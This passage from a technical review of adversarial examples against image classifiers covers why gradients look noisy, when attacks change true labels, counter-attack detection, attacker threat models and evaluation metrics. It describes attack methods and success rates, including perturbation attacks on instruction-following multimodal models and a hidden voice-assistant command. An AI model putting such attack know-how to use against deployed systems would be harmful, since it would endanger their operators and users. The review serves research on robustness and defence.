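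Their explanation starts from the fact that a ReLU network's gradient is a sum over all the routes through its active units. Assume that each input activates half the units in a layer and that any two inputs share a quarter of them. Of the units active for one input, only half are then active for the other. The share of common routes halves at every layer, and the correlation between the two gradients after $L$ layers is

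$$\frac{1}{2^L}.$$

For 24 layers this is about one in 17 million. Residual networks such as ResNet-50 add each block's input to its output, so part of the signal passes through unchanged whatever the input. In a simplified residual network, the correlation falls as $(3/4)^L$. With batch normalisation, which standardises each unit's inputs, it falls only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{L}$. For a 100-layer network of this kind, Balduzzi and colleagues calculate a correlation of 0.1, or 0.7 if each block's contribution is scaled down to a tenth.

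These results apply to networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect the effect to weaken as the networks train. Also, a photograph and a copy changed by a few brightness levels should activate mostly the same units, so the assumption about shared units fits them less well than it fits two different photographs.

At the scale of an attack, the gradients of some untrained networks are in fact steady. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, prove that a single gradient step changes the label given by a random two-class convolutional network with a probability of at least 95%. Typically the step's length is around $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the image's own length, up to a constant. Their argument for a path that follows the gradient continuously uses three bounds, each of which holds with high probability:

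- the network's output is at most $a$ in size;
- the gradient at the original image has length at least $C$;
- the gradient changes by at most $C/3$ anywhere within a distance $2a/C$.

The gradient's length then stays above $2C/3$ over that distance, so following it changes the output by at least $(2a/C)(2C/3) = 4a/3$. This is more than $a$, so the output changes sign. The third bound also implies that the gradient stays within about 20 degrees of its original direction, so the path is nearly straight.

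The proof requires a fixed number of layers, layers that do not widen much, and a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU, so it does not contradict the results for very deep ReLU networks. It does show that a network can be easy to fool without having shattered gradients, and that gradients which decorrelate between distant inputs may still be steady along an attack path.

Unsteady gradients may also explain part of the noise within a single gradient. SmoothGrad makes gradients more readable by averaging them over many randomly perturbed copies of the image, which cancels out noise that differs between copies. In *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that the result stopped improving after about 50 to 70 copies, with some noise still visible. They attribute much of the remaining noise to SmoothGrad itself,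 which pushed 12.6% of the pixel values outside the valid range in a test on 1,000 images. None of this involves an attack rule, so the raw gradient is already noisy before an attack takes its sign.

### Patterns from strides and pooling

A network's architecture can add fine patterns to the gradient. Many convolutional networks shrink the image by moving a filter two pixels at a time. In one dimension, a filter three pixels wide then covers every second pixel twice and the pixels between them once. If all the filter weights and later derivatives equal 1, the gradient along the row alternates between 2 and 1 regardless of the image.

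A sign step would erase this stripe, because every entry of the gradient is positive. With filter weights of 1, 1 and −2, however, the gradient alternates between −1 and 1, and the sign step reproduces the stripe at full strength. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each block, so it passes the derivative to that value's position and gives the other positions zero. Pooling raw pixels in two-by-two blocks would therefore make three quarters of the gradient zero.

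These patterns depend on the weights as well as the layout, so training can strengthen or cancel them. But if the layout were the main cause of noise-like perturbations, retraining the same architecture should not remove them.

### Weights that the training data never change

Training may also leave some of the classifier's weights at their random starting values. If a pixel is black, with value zero, in every training image, the first-layer weights attached to it never receive an update. When an attacker brightens that pixel, those weights can affect the classifier's output.

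Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, turn this idea into a theorem. Their network has $h$ hidden units and computes

$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{h} u_i \max(0,\, w_i \cdot x),$$

and the sign of $N(x)$ gives the class. The output weights $u_i$ stay fixed at $\pm 1/\sqrt{h}$, and gradient descent trains only the first-layer weights $w_i$, starting from normally distributed values with variance $1/n$. All the training inputs lie in a flat subspace of the $n$-dimensional input space, which leaves $\ell$ dimensions unused.

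Every update to $w_i$ is a weighted sum of training inputs, so it lies in the same subspace. The part of $w_i$ at right angles to the subspace never moves. For an input $x$ in the subspace that activates $k$ hidden units, the part of the gradient at right angles to the data satisfies

$$\|\nabla_{\perp} N(x)\|_2 \ge \sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2hn}}$$

with a probability of at least $1 - e^{-\ell/16}$. If half the units are active and half the dimensions are unused, this is at least 0.35, however long the training lasts.

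A large gradient does not guarantee a nearby boundary on a curved function, so a second theorem constructs the perturbation. It lies entirely at right angles to the data, and its length is at most

$$8\sqrt{2}\,|N(x)|\,\frac{h}{k'}\sqrt{\frac{n}{\ell}},$$

where $k'$ counts the active units whose output weights oppose the current prediction. Its direction depends only on the predicted class, so one pattern can fool the network on many inputs.

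The second theorem requires many more unused dimensions than hidden units: $\ell \ge 32(h-1)\log(h^2 n)$. With CIFAR-10's 3,072 input values, this limits the network to eight hidden units. Real photographs also do not lie exactly in a subspace. Melamed and colleagues show that 216 dimensions capture 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10, but the remaining 5% still updates the weights in the other directions. The theorems establish a mechanism, but not how much it matters in a large image classifier.

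Melamed and colleagues show that, in their setting, two changes can make the network more robust to perturbations at right angles to the data. One is to start from smaller weights, which leaves smaller random remnants. The other is to penalize the squared size of the weights, which shrinks the remnants during training because fitting the data does not rebuild them.

This account attributes the noisy appearance to a part of the gradient that is a sum of random numbers. It explains transfer less well. Two networks with independent starting weights have unrelated remnants, so a perturbation that exploits them in one network should not fool the other. Yet about half of PGD's adversarial examples in Nakkiran's CIFAR-10 test also fooled a separately trained network. Something the networks share, such as non-robust features or similar interference between features, must explain why those examples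 transferred.

Directions in which the data vary only slightly may matter more in practice than directions in which they never vary. Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, treat low-variance directions as off-manifold. Gradient descent must take steps short enough for the high-variance directions, where the loss curves most, so it makes slow progress in the low-variance ones. They prove this for logistic regression and two-layer linear networks. In their illustration, wing length separates most birds from most insects, but only the presence of a beak separates a hummingbird from a large insect. A classifier learns the beak rule more slowly than the wing rule, so its boundary can remain too close to the data even after the classifier labels every example correctly.

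Haldar and colleagues also point out that removing unused dimensions before training does not make a classifier robust in practice, as it should if those dimensions were the main cause of fragility. They argue that the classes overlap in the high-variance directions, so the classifier still needs the directions it learns badly. In their experiments, much longer ordinary training improved robustness, as did optimisation methods that correct for the difference in curvature.

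Measurements on larger networks confirm that gradients point mostly off the manifold. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2025) estimated the manifold with Stable Diffusion's image decoder. For two face-recognition networks, it measured the length of the gradient's component along the manifold as a fraction of the gradient's full length. The averages were about 0.15 and 0.18, barely above the value for a random vector. Training one of the networks to raise this fraction increased it from 0.175 to 0.406 and made the gradients more readable, while test accuracy fell from 96.5% to 91.8%. The architecture stayed the same, so architecture alone did not determine how noisy the gradients were.

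### Keeping the attack and changing the classifier

The clearest evidence comes from running the same attack on differently trained classifiers. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) applied ten steps of PGD, with a budget of 4/255, to ordinary and robust ImageNet classifiers of the same architectures. The perturbations looked like noise for the ordinary classifiers but strongly resembled the attacked photographs for the robust ones. Since the update rule and budget were the same, the difference must come from the classifiers.

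They also compared the size of the loss gradient at each pixel with the strength of the image's edges there. The table gives the correlation between the logarithms of the two, averaged over 10,000 images, for one transformer architecture trained in four ways.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Correlation with edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | −0.44 |
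| Penalty on gradient size | 77.78% | 51.58% | 0.57 |
| Adversarial | 77.20% | 56.12% | 0.57 |
| Gradients matched to edges | 76.80% | 35.02% | 0.39 |

The ordinary network's gradient is largest in flat areas of the picture, where a person sees little of interest, but after adversarial training it is largest along edges. Researchers call gradients that resemble the image in this way perceptually aligned. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton asked in 2019 whether all robust classifiers have them.

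Training with a gradient penalty also produces the alignment, so the alignment doesn't come only from training on attacked images. This method uses only unaltered photographs and adds to the training loss a multiple of $\epsilon\|g\|_1$, the predicted rise in loss under FGSM. Ordinary training has no such term, so the classifier can be sensitive to patterns that never help it without increasing its training loss. The penalty increases the loss for any sensitivity, so the classifier probably keeps only the sensitivity it needs for classification.

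The penalty works much better when the gradient changes smoothly. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with the penalty, it reached 6.8% accuracy under AutoAttack with ReLUs and 30.0% with a smooth alternative. Adversarial training gave similar accuracy with either activation, at 31.6% and 32.6% respectively.

The last row of the table shows a test of the reverse causal direction. The training rewarded gradients whose pattern matched the image's edges but did not directly limit their size. Robust accuracy rose from zero to 35%, which Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues take as significant evidence that perceptual similarity causes robustness. They contrast this with earlier work by Ganz, Kawar and Elad, who matched gradients to images typical of each class and gained robustness on small datasets but little on a larger one. Because the researchers intervened on the gradients,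 the result is stronger evidence than a correlation. But the training may also have shrunk the gradients as a side effect, and smaller gradients would raise robustness regardless of their pattern.

The attack still contributes some of the noise. For robust classifiers, the PGD perturbations resembled the photographs less than the raw gradients did. For ordinary classifiers, they looked even noisier than the gradients, except on images with very flat backgrounds. This would be expected from taking the sign, though the comparison was made by eye on a small set of images. Perturbations that follow edges also don't necessarily explain the misclassification, since the outline of a dog shows where the classifier is sensitive but not why the label became "cat".

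### How many directions a class fills

Salvatore and colleagues propose a broader cause in the classifier: each class occupies far too much of pixel space. They consider all the images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. To sample this region, they start from random pixel values, follow the gradient until the confidence passes 90%, and repeat from new random values. They then measure how many directions the samples spread in, using the participation ratio

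$$\frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance along the $j$-th principal direction. If the variance is equal in all 3,072 directions, the ratio is 3,072. If it is all in one direction, the ratio is 1.

The ratio was about 3,060 for a standard CIFAR-10 network and about 10 for real images of one class. (The estimate of about 20 for real images comes from a different method, based on distances between neighbouring samples.) Across 18 networks, the ratio tended to fall as robust accuracy rose, but was still about 250 for the most robust ones. The samples from the standard network looked like noise. Only the most robust networks produced some recognisable horses, dogs and deer, which were among the classes with the lowest ratios.

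The proposed explanation for fragility is that a region extending in nearly every direction comes close to nearly every image, so a small change is enough to enter it. Salvatore and colleagues derive this for a toy model in which the region is an ellipsoid with a random centre. The expected squared distance from a random image falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid's dimension rises to 3,072. Samples in the real networks also travelled less far to reach classes with higher ratios.

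None of this shows that the high dimension causes the fragility. Nobody trained any of the 18 networks to have a lower dimension, so adversarial training could have lowered the dimension and raised the robustness independently. The derivation also covers only ellipsoids, and the class regions of a deep network may have quite different shapes.

The sampling method could produce the correlation by itself. The samples start as random pixel values, which spread almost equally in all 3,072 directions. On a fragile network, they reach 90% confidence after a short move, so they keep nearly all of that spread and the measured dimension stays high. On a robust network, they have to travel farther, so the gradient can reshape them more. Fragility would then cause the high measurement rather than result from it. Starting from photographs would test this. On a fragile network, the samples should then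 spread about as much as the photographs do, and the ratio should drop sharply. Salvatore and colleagues did repeat their sampling from photographs, but they used it to compare distances, which were only slightly shorter than from random pixels.

### Experiments that would apportion the blame

A direct test would run the sign rule, the plain gradient and momentum on ordinary, adversarially trained and gradient-penalised versions of the same network, starting from the same images. Researchers would have to compare the attacks at an equal rise in loss, because a rule that takes longer steps also moves the image further. For each pairing of rule and network, they could measure how sharply the path turns and how closely the final perturbation follows the image's edges. Comparing rules on one network would show how much of the irregularity comes from the attack, and comparing networks under one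 rule would show how much comes from the classifier. The two effects may not simply add, since a rule that zigzags on one network may run straight on another.

Finding out how much each part of the classifier contributes to the irregularity would require changing one suspected cause at a time. Removing strides and pooling would test whether patterns from the network's layout contribute, and replacing ReLUs with smooth units would test whether sudden jumps in the gradient do. Training with a penalty on the participation ratio, but without attacked images, would test whether a lower dimension by itself makes the classifier more robust.

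If remnants of the random starting weights contribute to the irregularity, two networks that start from the same weights but train on different photographs should share more of their adversarial perturbations than two networks with different starting weights. The extra agreement should appear mainly in directions where the photographs hardly vary.

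## When is a boundary crossing a mistake that matters?

A successful attack moves an image across the classifier's decision boundary, however irregular the path. The new prediction is a mistake only if the image's true label has stayed the same. People also have a boundary where they would stop calling an image a 3 and start calling it a 5, and it may differ from the classifier's. Even a clear mistake may do little harm if a small further change to the image undoes it, or if real attackers have easier ways to get what they want.

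### When the true label changes and the prediction does not

A classifier's boundary can lie too close to an image, so that a meaningless change alters the prediction. Ordinary attacks search for this fault. The boundary can also lie too far away, so that the prediction stays the same after a change that gives the image a different true label. The altered image is then called an invariance adversarial example. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed that they could alter the class-specific content of almost any MNIST or ImageNet image without changing a network's hidden activations.

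The extreme case is a classifier that gives every input the same label. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, point out that no perturbation can change its prediction, so every ordinary attack on it fails. (Its robust accuracy would still be only 10% on ten equally common classes, because that measure also counts ordinary errors.)

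Their more practical example is a classifier that first rounds every pixel of a handwritten digit to black or white. Most MNIST pixels are already close to 0 or 1, so a change of 0.4 rarely alters the rounded image, and the classifier is highly robust to such changes. But an attacker can add strokes with a brightness of 0.4 that turn a 1 into a 4 for a human reader. Rounding erases these strokes, so the classifier still labels the image a 1.

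High accuracy on test data does not rule out this fault. Jacobsen and colleagues used points on two spheres with the same centre, in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. Their classifier uses distance from the centre, calculated without 10 of the coordinates, and is almost 100% accurate on test points. A typical inner point has 2% of its squared length in the 10 unused coordinates. Increasing the length of that part by about 0.7 moves the point to the outer sphere and changes its true class, but the prediction stays the same because the coordinates the classifier uses have not changed. An ordinary attack that keeps inner points on the inner sphere always fails, so testing the classifier only with such attacks would make it look perfect.

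### The experiment on handwritten digits

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) used human labels to measure the problem. For each MNIST test digit, their program shifted and rotated training images of other digits to find the closest match, then made the test digit more like that match, within a limit on the size of the change. The program uses no classifier, so the same altered digits can test any model. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit.

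Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the digit agreed on a new label.

| Alteration | Digits with a new label |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| A small number of pixels, by any amount | 55% |
| $\ell_\infty$ budget 0.3, by program | 21% |
| $\ell_\infty$ budget 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| $\ell_\infty$ budget 0.4, by program | 37% |
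| $\ell_\infty$ budget 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The successful alterations in the second row changed a median of 25 pixels out of 784.

Tramèr and colleagues then ran several classifiers on the digits whose human label had changed, and recorded how often each classifier gave the new label.

| Classifier | Few pixels | Budget 0.3 | Budget 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained at $\ell_\infty$ budget 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
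| Binary-ABS, another defence | 47% | 0% | 8% |

Every robust classifier tested agreed with people less often than the undefended one did. Two of the adversarially trained classifier's figures, 56% and 16%, come from changes larger than or different from those it was trained to resist, so they do not contradict any claim made for it. The figures at 0.3 come from only a few images. They are lower than those at 0.4 because a smaller change that alters a person's answer is less likely to alter a classifier's.

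The most striking case is a defence whose designers proved that, for at least 87% of MNIST test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel can alter the classifier's correct prediction. On the 100 digits that the program altered at that budget, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the hand-altered digits, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct about the predictions, but 87% measures accuracy only if the true label also stays the same for every change within the budget, and at 0.4 it often does not.

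### Why a larger budget can reward the wrong answer

Let $\epsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest perturbation that gives image $x$ a different true label:

$$\epsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\delta\| : c(x+\delta) \neq c(x)\}.$$

The definition excludes changes that only make the image unrecognisable. If the budget is larger than $\epsilon^*(x)$, it allows a change that gives the image a new true label, and the classifier must get the changed image wrong to pass the usual test.

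Suppose the true label of an image changes at a distance of 0.2. One classifier's boundary is also at 0.2, while another's is at 0.35. At a budget of 0.3, the first classifier fails the robustness test and the second passes, even though the first is always right and the second is wrong about every image between 0.2 and 0.35. At a budget of 0.1, both classifiers pass.

A small budget avoids rewarding the second classifier but leaves other mistakes untested, because norms are a poor match for human judgement. Tramèr and colleagues show a photograph of a goldfinch with two perturbations of the same $\ell_2$ length. One replaces the bird with a pineapple, and the other is random noise that is almost invisible. A classifier should change its prediction for the pineapple and ignore the noise, but any $\ell_2$ budget includes either both perturbations or neither.

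A better distance measure would solve this if it always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. But constructing such a measure is provably as hard as solving the classification task itself, because anyone who had it could classify a new image perfectly by copying the label of the nearest known example.

MNIST contains only clean, centred digits, so training never penalises a robust classifier for keeping a label after the digit has changed. Training can also reward the use of crude features. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 within MNIST and is hard to alter with a budget of 0.4, but it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. Training on shifted and rotated digits made the classifiers agree more with people, but those trained at large budgets still did worse than an undefended one.

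The problem is probably much smaller for photographs at the usual budgets of 4/255 and 8/255. The examples that Tramèr and colleagues collect from other work use larger changes. A patterned perturbation of 16/255 can make a cat look like a shower-curtain print, and perturbations of 25/255 can reliably fool people on CIFAR-10. Most crossings at 8/255 are therefore likely to be real mistakes. However, some CIFAR-10 defences aim for robustness at 32/255, and tests at that size may partly reward errors.

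A classifier can keep its original prediction even after an image has been changed a great deal. In *A New Type of Adversarial Examples*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reverse a sign-gradient attack, taking steps that lower the loss instead of raising it, and let the perturbation grow. With a perturbation size of 80/255, nearly a third of the brightness range, Inception v3 still gave the original label to altered versions of about 81% of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Three other networks did so for fewer than 5%. They say people can hardly classify the altered images. But an unrecognisable image has no new true label for the classifier to miss, so keeping the old label is weaker evidence of error than calling a legible 5 a 3.

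### Robust classifiers and human categories

Robust accuracy covers only images within a small distance of real photographs, so it does not show where a classifier switches from one class to another farther away. Reznik, Sipper, Lapid and Golan compared these more distant boundaries with people's in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*.

They took four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers and, for each pair, searched for images that the two classified differently. The search adjusted the inputs of BigGAN, a network that generates realistic pictures, until one classifier assigned high confidence to one class (golden retriever, say) and the other assigned high confidence to a different class (lion). The search used no gradients, so gradient masking could not affect it. It produced 1,008 images. Sixty people then chose between the two classes, with ten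 judging each image.

Each classifier matched people's choices at about chance, 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, on the images made to target it. A person's choice matched the majority answer of the other nine people who saw the image 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers stayed near 50% even on images where all ten people agreed.

Part of this result follows from the design. People chose between two labels and the two classifiers always disagreed, so each answer matched exactly one of them. The four scores therefore average 50%, however good the classifiers are. Individual scores could still have been far from 50%. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one classifier's predictions, that classifier scored 85.5% to 87.9%. The near-chance scores show that none of the four classifiers is much closer to people than the others, but they are a poor estimate of how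 often robust classifiers agree with people in general.

A fairer estimate comes from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the images. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average (range 60.7% to 73.2%), while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. This comparison still uses images on which robust classifiers disagree, so the gap on ordinary photographs is probably smaller.

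Classifiers with higher accuracy under PGD did not agree with people measurably more often, but 17 highly ranked classifiers are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. The study also compared only robust classifiers, so it does not show whether adversarial training moves a classifier's boundary towards people's or away from it. Reznik and colleagues describe earlier work on MNIST and CIFAR-10 which suggests that the training moves the boundary towards people's, because people tended to agree with the robust classifier when it disagreed with an ordinary one.

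The generated images show that a classifier can resist small perturbations and still place the boundary between lions and retrievers differently than people do. This does not contradict the robust accuracies of these classifiers, because the images are not small changes to photographs.

### Crossings that a small push undoes

Even when an attack produces a real mistake, the image may be so close to the boundary that the mistake is easy to reverse. In the four-pixel example, the original image is 0.438 from the boundary. DeepFool moves it 2% farther than that distance, so the attacked image is only about 0.009 past the boundary.

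*Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack* (Rottmann, Maag and colleagues, 2020) uses this difference to detect attacks. The detector runs the Carlini–Wagner attack on every incoming image and measures how large a perturbation is needed to change the label. If the perturbation is unusually small, someone has probably attacked the image already.

They also prove that the method works perfectly in the limit. The first attack approaches a point on the boundary as it runs. Suppose it stops within a distance $\epsilon$ of that point (here $\epsilon$ is not a budget), and that the network is linear within each of the regions that meet there. With small enough steps, the second attack then stays within $3\epsilon$ of the point until it crosses back. An attacker who runs the first attack for longer to minimise the perturbation shrinks $\epsilon$ towards zero, which makes the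 attack easier to detect. Unattacked images stay where they were, so the two groups separate completely.

The detector's score is how often a randomly chosen attacked image needs a smaller second perturbation than a randomly chosen original. When both attacks used the $\ell_2$ norm, the score was 99.1% on CIFAR-10 and 96.0% on ImageNet. The second attack also restored the original class for 4,997 of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and 486 of 500 ImageNet images.

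*Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) uses the same effect to recover an attacked image's original label. A self-driving car that detects an attack on a road sign still has to determine whether the sign is a stop sign. After a detector flags an image, the method pushes the image away from its current label until the prediction changes, then accepts the new prediction.

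This recovered the original label for more than 90% of images under untargeted attacks, across seven attack methods and three datasets, and needed only tiny pushes. On CIFAR-10, the Carlini–Wagner attack changed images by an average $\ell_2$ length of 0.157, and a push of about 0.0005 was enough to reverse the attack.

The original label is much harder to recover when the attack goes further past the boundary. When Morimoto and colleagues used a single sign step to reach the class that the classifier had ranked fifth, the method recovered the original label only 12% to 17% of the time. On CIFAR-10, these perturbations were more than eight times as long as those aimed at the second-ranked class. A long straight step can carry the image so far that the nearest boundary leads to a third class. Iterative attacks aimed at the same fifth-ranked classes moved the image a shorter distance, and the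 recovery rate was still 81% to 95% for the basic iterative method and the Carlini–Wagner attack.

The high recovery rates mostly apply to attacks that stop soon after crossing the boundary. PGD on an undefended classifier normally continues to the edge of its perturbation budget, and an attacker who expects a counter-attack can raise the Carlini–Wagner confidence parameter to get a larger margin. Rottmann and colleagues leave the effect of that parameter to future work and do not claim that attackers cannot bypass their detector. Adaptive attacks have defeated a detector that relied on attacked images being unstable under noise.

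When an attack moves an image only slightly past the decision boundary, the classifier still errs on that image, but the error may not survive image compression or a deliberate repair. A tester can check whether the error is likely to survive by measuring the distance from the attacked image back to the boundary.

### What attackers can do, and what they bother to do

Small budgets make most sense if an attacker has to keep the change invisible. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that defence papers rarely justify this assumption with a real security problem. They distinguish five degrees of freedom that an attacker might have:

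- **Indistinguishable perturbation.** The attacker receives an input and may change it only in ways a person cannot detect.
- **Content-preserving perturbation.** The attacker may change the input visibly but must keep its content. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the viewers want the match and don't mind the damage.
- **Non-suspicious input.** The attacker may create any input that seems ordinary, such as an advertisement containing a hidden command to a voice assistant.
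- **Content-constrained input.** The attacker may create any input that carries the required content. A malicious program, for example, must still do its damage.
- **Unconstrained input.** The attacker may submit anything.

Most of the defences that Gilmer and colleagues criticise address only the first case. A detector of pirated video could resist every change of 8/255 and still miss a cropped stream. Their criticism is aimed at work that claims to improve security. They exempt research on small perturbations that has other aims, such as understanding how classifiers generalise.

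Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues state a related objection in the title of their 2023 paper, *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that they could not identify anyone who had computed gradients to carry out a real attack.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about network intrusion detection systems. Outsiders normally cannot access such a system's weights or query it freely. The features of network traffic also constrain one another, so an attacker cannot change each one independently, as a sign step does. According to the paper, the most practical attacks are simple changes made without any knowledge of the model.

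The lack of known cases is reasonable evidence that gradient-based attacks are rare, though successful attackers have little reason to publish their methods. But attackers could still find a model's mistakes without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) answers the objection by noting that an attacker could try random changes and keep the best. Label-only attacks such as HopSkipJump need no gradients either.

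Defenders of small-budget tests, including Carlini and colleagues, reply that the tests are a minimum requirement rather than a forecast of what attackers will do. Jacobsen and colleagues criticize norm budgets but still call robustness within them "a useful benchmark task".

The reply is a sound defence of the test as long as the budget is too small to change the true label, but it is less persuasive as a reason to spend money on passing it. If cropping already defeats the piracy detector, making the detector resist changes of 8/255 will not stop anyone from streaming the match. The operator would gain more by testing crops first. The priorities would be different for a system whose attackers must hide their changes.

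### Adding to the success rate

In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) argue that medical-imaging researchers should report image quality and perturbation size alongside the success rate. They ran seven attacks on seven networks and four medical datasets, with perturbation budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. Across 3,500 combinations, success rate barely correlated with structural similarity (a standard measure of how closely two images match), a second quality score or the perturbation's $\ell_2$ length. The strongest correlation for either family of networks was −0.17.

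The experiment is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the success rate hardly varied with the budget. For attacks that transferred between convolutional networks, the rate stayed between 75.5% and 79.0% while the budget grew sixteenfold. It was already close to its maximum at the smallest budget and could not rise much as image quality fell, so one would expect only a weak correlation between success rate and image quality.

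The networks had also been trained on ImageNet and never fine-tuned on the medical images. Curl and colleagues define success as the share of inputs that a network misclassifies after the attack. A network that has never learned to classify skin lesions would misclassify many of them without any attack, so some of the reported success may be ordinary error. The recommendation does not depend on the correlation, however, because a changed label doesn't show whether a radiologist would notice the change to the image.

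Checking the true label addresses a different weakness. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecisionRobust*, tested models that read an instruction and a text or image and return a decision, such as which button to press on a screen. They report the usual success rate and a stricter one:

$$\text{checked success rate} = \frac{\text{correct before, wrong after, and the right answer unchanged}}{\text{correct before}}.$$

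To decide whether the right answer had changed, they gave the attacked input to two other AI models without the reference answer. They counted the right answer as unchanged only if both models recovered it. The table shows results for image perturbations with a budget of 8/255, optimised against the first three models together.

| Model | Success rate | Checked success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Imajev-4B | 77.7% | 62.8% |
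| Visual-Jev-4B | 82.8% | 64.5% |
| Jev-Omni | 72.3% | 56.3% |
| OneJev-4B (transfer) | 39.8% | 32.4% |
| StandardOne-8B (transfer) | 7.0% | 6.2% |

The reduction was larger for attacks on text, where changing a few words can easily change the right answer. On Jev, the model used to build those attacks, the success rate fell from 69.7% to 36.6%.

A failed check does not prove that the right answer changed. The checking models can misread a table or get a geometry question wrong, and the perturbation might fool them too. At 8/255 these errors may account for much of the reduction, since such small changes rarely alter what an image shows. The true rate of label-preserving success probably lies between the two columns. Human labels would narrow the range but cost more.

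| Measure | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate at a fixed budget | How often the attack changes a correct prediction | Whether the true label changed too |
| Smallest perturbation found | An upper limit on the distance to the boundary | Whether the mistake survives a small push |
| Distance back to the boundary | How easily the mistake reverses | Whether another attack could go deeper |
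| Checked success rate | How often a label-preserving change causes a mistake, if the checks are reliable | Failures to respond when the true label changes |
| Agreement with people on relabelled images | Whether the classifier responds to meaningful changes | Whether it resists meaningless ones |
| Image-quality score | How much the attack degraded the image | Whether the prediction is wrong |
| Success using a real attacker's options | The risk from that kind of attacker | The risk from attackers with other options |

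Curl and colleagues plan to combine success, image quality and perturbation size into a single score. That score would need fixed weights, but how much each part matters depends on the use. Visible damage to the image hardly matters to someone streaming a pirated boxing match, but it could ruin an attack on a scan that a radiologist will inspect. Reporting the three measures separately lets each user judge the risk that applies to them.
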